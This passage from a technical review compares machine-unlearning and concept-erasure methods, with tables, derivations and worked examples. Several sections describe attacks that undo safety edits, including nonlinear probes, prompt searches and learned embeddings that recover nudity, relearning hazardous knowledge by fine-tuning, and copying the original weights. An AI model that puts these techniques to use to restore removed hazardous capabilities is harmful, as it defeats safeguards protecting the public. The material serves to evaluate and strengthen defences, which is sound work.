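Ronchetti gives no running times. The trained version takes 100 optimisation steps, while the closed-form version needs only forward passes and a singular value decomposition for each edited layer. Both edits fold into the weights, so they add no computation afterwards. The protected directions took up only 8% of each edited layer on average, so a lack of space for the edits does not explain the weak forgetting. It is more likely that forgetting was weak because the edits covered only attention outputs in the last quarter of the layers, while the knowledge was also available elsewhere.

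### Stronger trained methods for language models

Ronchetti's comparison leaves out the usual trained methods for this task. One is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model to move its embeddings of hazardous text towards a random vector while keeping its other embeddings unchanged. Unlike SCRUB, which targets the model's outputs, RMU targets its embeddings.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) narrows the target further. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. CRISP selects the features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then trains the model to keep them inactive on the hazardous text. The table shows results for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B, including those for ELM, another trained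 method. Fluency is a score from 0 to 2 for text the model writes on the subject.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Harmless biology | General knowledge | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

On hazardous cybersecurity questions, CRISP lowered the same model's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4%, while general knowledge fell by 2.3 points. The closed-form edit to Granite lowered hazardous cybersecurity accuracy by less, and general knowledge fell by 11 points. The comparison is indirect because the models and question splits differ, but it gives no reason to prefer the closed-form edit where training is feasible.

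Projections can also guide training. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) modify RMU by choosing its random vector from directions unrelated to the forgotten topic and by penalising weight changes outside the topic's directions. They report 3.22% better forgetting than RMU on the cybersecurity questions.

### Editing only the relevant questions

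The best results for a method without training come from one that leaves most inputs alone. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, present GUARD-IT, which groups the texts to forget into clusters and stores the mean embedding p of each. It subtracts the part of p that lies along the retained texts' mean embedding r, which leaves

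v = p − ((p · r)/(r · r)) r.

When a question resembles one of the clusters, GUARD-IT subtracts a multiple of v from the model's embedding at one layer and rescales the result to the embedding's original length. It leaves the model unedited for all other questions.

Turani and colleagues tested GUARD-IT on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about some fictional authors and remember facts about others. They compared it with 12 methods that edit weights and 4 that act only when the model runs, using three Llama models and two sizes of forget set. GUARD-IT was the only method that forgot substantially in all six combinations of model and forget-set size without making the model less useful or its answers incoherent. On the largest model with the larger forget set, however, the trained method UNDIAL scored 0.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with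 0.58 for GUARD-IT.

The gate accounts for much of this success. When Turani and colleagues applied a single vector to every input of the smallest model, its usefulness score fell to zero. But forgetting also required the edit. When they kept the gate and replaced the edit with an instruction to refuse, the forgetting score on the smaller forget set fell from 0.68 to 0.13, because the model still assigned a high probability to the answers it was meant to forget.

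Preparing GUARD-IT's vectors took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor, and an operator can inspect or withdraw any of the vectors. But the facts to be forgotten stay in the weights, so GUARD-IT keeps them out of the model's output only while the operator controls how the model runs.

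## Recovering an erased concept

Whether a concept counts as removed depends on what someone can do to get it back. A customer of a hosted service can reword a request. A company that receives embeddings can train any classifier on them, and a person who downloads a model can train it further or read its inner layers.

The mildest test is to train a new linear probe for the erased concept. LEACE passes this test by construction on the data used to fit the eraser, while SalUn failed it on CIFAR-10.

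### Nonlinear probes in theory

A nonlinear probe can also use differences in spread, which LEACE leaves in place. One remedy is to compute nonlinear features of the embedding, such as squares and products, and erase the concept linearly from those. Kernel methods do this with very large sets of features, but *LEACE* notes that erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against other kernels.

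Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such an eraser guards only against linear classifiers on the chosen features. For example, the cats could be at −1 and 1 and the dogs at −3 and 3, with x and x² as the features. The mean of x² is 1 for cats and 9 for dogs, so a linear eraser replaces x² with its overall mean, 5, and keeps x. A classifier can then recompute x² from x and separate the animals perfectly.

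To rule out recovery of the concept, the erased embedding has to be statistically independent of it. Akbari and colleagues' version of this problem has no closed-form solution, so their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks that each remove some of the remaining dependence.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much an eraser can keep if it removes a concept completely. Let A be the concept, X the embedding and Z the erased embedding. I(Z;X) is the information, in bits, that Z carries about X. Because the eraser sees only X,

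I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X|A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero. The second can't exceed H(X|A), the uncertainty about the embedding that remains once the concept is known.

Suppose there are four equally likely embeddings, two for cats and two for dogs. Identifying an embedding takes 2 bits, one of which is the species, so at most 1 bit can remain after the species is erased. An eraser reaches this limit if it sends the first cat and the first dog to one point, and the second cat and the second dog to another. If the cats were split 50–50 between their two embeddings and the dogs 90–10, an eraser without randomness would have to send every animal to the same point to hide the species. The paper uses randomised erasers for such data.

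On artificial data, LEACE and INLP kept much of the embedding but also much of the concept. FaRM and KRaM, two trained nonlinear erasers, removed the concept but lost much of the rest. The paper's own erasers removed the concept completely and, when the classes had matching distributions, reached the limit. This is compatible with the conjecture in *LEACE* about nonlinear erasure, because these erasers require the data's distribution, which the method has to estimate from samples for real embeddings.

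*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn an embedding X into a representation Z, and a decoder to rebuild X from Z and the concept's value. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of the concept, then Z keeps as much information as possible. The proof assumes that everything else in the embedding is independent of the concept. This assumption fails for gender and profession, which are correlated, so no eraser can hide one and fully preserve the other. The paper also doesn't guarantee that training will meet both conditions.

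### How much nonlinear probes recover

*MANCE* measures how well erased concepts can be recovered from the embeddings of 13 language models. The concepts were gender, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After each edit, a new small neural network was trained to predict the concept. The table shows how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common class. The table includes only edits that lowered accuracy on a related property, such as profession, by at most five points.

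| Method | Type | Accuracy above guessing, in points | Cases at chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Closed form | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | Repeated linear classifiers | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| LEACE, then removal of differences in spread | Closed form | 8.9 | 16 of 38 |
| The same two steps, then MANCE | Trained | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

A second closed-form step halved what remained after LEACE. The results behind these averages vary widely between concepts. Linear methods already removed sycophancy, so LEACE must have left considerably more than 18.6 points for gender and safety.

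The comparison favours iterative methods because the researchers chose the best step of each run by its score on the test data. Iterative methods are also slower. MANCE took about eight minutes to erase gender, while LEACE took a few seconds.

On CLIP embeddings of faces, LEACE and INLP left 4 to 7 points across 40 attributes. MANCE left close to zero, but some attributes were hard to separate from others, such as "male" from "wearing lipstick". It could erase only 19 of the 40 under the strictest limit on damage to the most closely correlated attributes. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports a similar trade-off for KRaM, which left less nonlinear information on several data sets but was often less accurate for the worst-served group.

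*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) trains a projection to make the classes' distributions match, and finds that the erased concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the projection keeps fewer dimensions.

A high recovery rate doesn't always mean that unlearning failed. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) studies image classifiers trained by several organisations that each hold part of the data. On CIFAR-10, the recovery rate from a reference model retrained without the deleted data was 83.3% with a linear probe and 86.7% with a small neural network. After unlearning by fine-tuning, the rates were 90.2% and 93.5%. When the goal is to delete records, the relevant figure is the gap of about 7 points between the unlearned and retrained models.

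### When an edit adds information

An edit can even make a concept easier to extract. EleutherAI describes Oracle LEACE, which uses each example's true label as well as its embedding. Let z be 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, let p be the share of cats, and let δ be the cats' mean minus the dogs' mean. The edit replaces x with

x + (p − z)δ.

This shifts each class as a whole until the means coincide. No other edit that guards the concept linearly moves the embeddings less.

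Suppose an embedding is a single number, and there are as many cats as dogs. Three quarters of the cats are at 1 and the rest at 0, while three quarters of the dogs are at 0 and the rest at 1. No classifier can be right more than 75% of the time. The means are 0.75 and 0.25, so Oracle LEACE moves every cat down by 0.25 and every dog up by 0.25. The cats are now at −0.25 and 0.75, and the dogs at 0.25 and 1.25. Both means are 0.5, so the concept is linearly guarded, but a nonlinear classifier can now identify every animal.

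Ordinary LEACE would move all the animals to 0.5. It can't add information about the label, because its output depends only on the embedding.

In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the output of Oracle LEACE often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on this output, and suggests using the method on frozen models, which can't adapt to the shifts it introduces.

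### Reworded prompts

Users of an image generator see its pictures but not its embeddings, so they would try to recover an erased concept by changing the prompt. UCE and CURE compute their edits from the text embeddings of a few phrases that name the concept. When Moon and colleagues used prompts that described an artist's style in many other ways, both edits left the style in about twice as many pictures as CASE, which takes its directions from activations. However, UCE removed characters and celebrities almost completely.

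Moon and colleagues then tested whether better prompts could improve the text directions. For Pikachu, they replaced the six short phrases with 6 to 50 natural prompts. This made both kinds of direction erase Pikachu more completely, but the text directions did more harm to other characters with each increase in the number of prompts. A few natural prompts were enough for the activation directions, and adding more improved retention.

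Protecting more characters had the opposite effect. Pikachu reappeared quickly with text directions and more slowly with activation directions. A likely reason is that the activations vary with the layer, the denoising step and the unfinished picture, so they cover more of the ways a concept can appear.

Deliberate attacks are harder to resist than ordinary paraphrases. The table shows how often four kinds of attack recovered nudity after an edit.

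| Method | Type | Prompt search, first method | Prompt search, second method | Learned embedding | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Closed form | 99.2% | 94.0% | 51.4% | 43.3% |
| CURE | Closed form | 98.3% | 98.0% | 32.4% | 60.0% |
| CASE | Closed form | 34.7% | 4.0% | 23.2% | 3.3% |
| ESD | Trained | 95.8% | 62.0% | 64.1% | 43.3% |
| MACE | Trained | 83.1% | 8.0% | 78.9% | 3.3% |

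CASE resisted attacks better than most trained methods, but it protected no other concepts in this test, so part of its robustness may come from removing more than nudity.

Nguyen, Tran and Pham propose in *SuMa* that learned-embedding attacks work because a concept occupies several directions. When they erased one learned embedding of a concept, other embeddings with a cosine of at least 0.6 to it also stopped producing the concept. A new search then found one with a cosine of only 0.3 to 0.4 that still produced it. In a trained eraser, removing two such embeddings together left an attack success rate of 85.32%, while removing three lowered it to 3.21%. A projection computed from a single name removes only one direction, so it probably has the same weakness.

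Wording also matters in language models. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) computed the weight update that makes a small Llama model forget "The capital of France is Paris". The update's effect on the same fact was 54% as strong in German as in English, 48% in Spanish, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. A service with users in many languages would have to test an edit in each language.

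### Further training

Anyone who can train an edited model can try to restore the concept by retraining. In the usual test, researchers train the model on some of the facts the edit was meant to remove, then ask about others they held back. If the model answers correctly, it probably still contained the held-back facts after the edit.

Direct comparisons between closed-form and trained edits are rare. The learned-embedding attack comes closest to one, because it trains a new input while the generator stays frozen. It succeeded least often against CASE, and less often against UCE than against ESD or MACE. These results don't suggest that training makes an edit harder to reverse.

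Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why relearning can be so fast. When they applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1 8B, its embeddings moved mainly along the directions in which they already varied most. Further training often reversed over 90% of this movement, but much less of the movement along minor directions. In their approximate analysis, the share recovered along a direction with variance σ² after T training steps is

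1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. By the time training has restored 95% of the change along a large direction, it has restored only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues studied trained methods, but closed-form edits probably have the same problem. Suppose an engineer removes direction q by replacing a layer's weights W with WP. The incoming embeddings still have a component along q, and each training step changes the weights in proportion to those embeddings. The layer's response to q therefore returns fastest when that component is large. ESC removes the directions along which the embeddings of the forgotten data are largest, so we should expect further training to restore the layer's response to those directions first.

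### Cleaning the update with projections

Sondej and Yang's CIR combines projections with training and takes the opposite approach to ESC. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is proportional to gaᵀ, where a is the incoming embedding and g is the gradient at the layer's output. Much of a represents general information, such as grammar or the idea of a capital city. As a result, unlearning the sentence about Paris also weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. Later training on related text can repair this damage and may also restore the forgotten fact.

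CIR removes the general part before it changes the weights:

1. Run the forget texts through the model and record a and g at each layer to be trained.
2. Compute the mean and the main directions of each set of vectors.
3. Project these out of every a and g. Sondej and Yang removed 24 directions from a and 36 from g.
4. Multiply the cleaned vectors to get the update, and recompute the directions after each pass through the texts.

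Suppose a is (10, 1, 0) for the sentence about Paris and (10, 0, 1) for the one about Madrid. An update computed from the Paris sentence changes the layer's output for the Madrid sentence 100/101, or 99%, as much as it changes the output for the Paris sentence. If CIR removes the first coordinate, the update no longer changes the output for the Madrid sentence. CIR therefore protects the large, shared directions that ESC would delete.

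Sondej and Yang also found that, in 50 unlearning runs, further training could undo only the forgetting that happened after the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%. They stop CIR when the loss on general text has risen by that amount.

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR with RMU and with MLP Breaking. MLP Breaking is Sondej and Yang's training objective, which makes the outputs of certain layers differ from the original ones. Xiao and colleagues also added their own technique, MCU (minor component unlearning), which removes the main directions before computing the loss. The table shows accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions and on general knowledge. Guessing gives 25%.

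| Method | General knowledge | Hazardous, after unlearning | Hazardous, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
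| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Without projections, further training restored almost all the hazardous knowledge. CIR made the largest difference with MLP Breaking, and MCU helped mainly in combination with it. CIR also preserved general knowledge much better than RMU alone.

These figures are more informative than the headline ratios for CIR. Sondej and Yang report that, after further training, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best competitor's on biology questions and 30 times on cybersecurity questions. In the paper's NeurIPS abstract, the ratios are 30 and 6. The ratios probably vary so much because the competitor's reduction was close to zero.

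CIR assumes that the directions common to many texts are irrelevant to what the model should forget. Sondej and Yang point out that this assumption suits facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may appear across many texts.

Another way to hinder recovery is R-ESC, which randomly remaps forgotten classes. Kang presents this as a defence against both probes and fine-tuning. R-ESC resisted linear probes much better than ESC did, but it resisted nonlinear probes only slightly better.

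### Access to the weights

Anyone who has the weights can skip ESC's projection and train a new head on the original embeddings, which would undo almost all of its effect. Edits that act only while the model runs, such as GUARD-IT and CARE, are just as easy to skip.

An edit folded into the weights can't be skipped in this way. The matrix WP no longer contains Wq, the layer's response to the removed direction, so a user has to relearn Wq or copy it from the original weights. Copying is easy for CLIP and Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public. A user can also relearn it by training a replacement for the edited layer, because the layer's input still contains the concept.

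Editing many layers leaves fewer intact copies of the concept, but usually leaves some. CASE changes all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not the text encoder, which can still distinguish Van Gogh from Monet. DAMP edits every stage of a classifier, but edits the early ones only weakly. *LEACE* erased the concept from the normalised copy of the embedding that each block of a language model takes as input, but the running embedding, to which each block adds its output, presumably still held it. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so someone with enough labelled examples can always train a model to recognise it, and editing many layers can only make that harder.

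A hosted service that returns only labels or pictures can therefore use an edit at a single point, such as ESC or CCUP, if the edit withstands reworded prompts. If it also returns embeddings, the operator has to consider nonlinear probes. If customers can fine-tune the model, the operator should keep the projection outside the trainable weights and test whether further training brings the concept back.

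An edit to a released model needs to withstand further training, and the evidence that it does is stronger for CIR than for the closed-form methods. However, the evidence for CIR covers only attackers who train on other facts from the same field. An attacker who already has the forgotten facts can teach them to the model again.

A researcher who wants to know whether a frozen model uses a concept at a particular layer can erase the concept there with LEACE, or with Oracle LEACE if the labels are available. An auditor verifying that a company removed a concept needs the model's weights and a retrained reference model. With only the service's outputs, the auditor could not probe the layers below the edit, where ESC leaves the concept intact.
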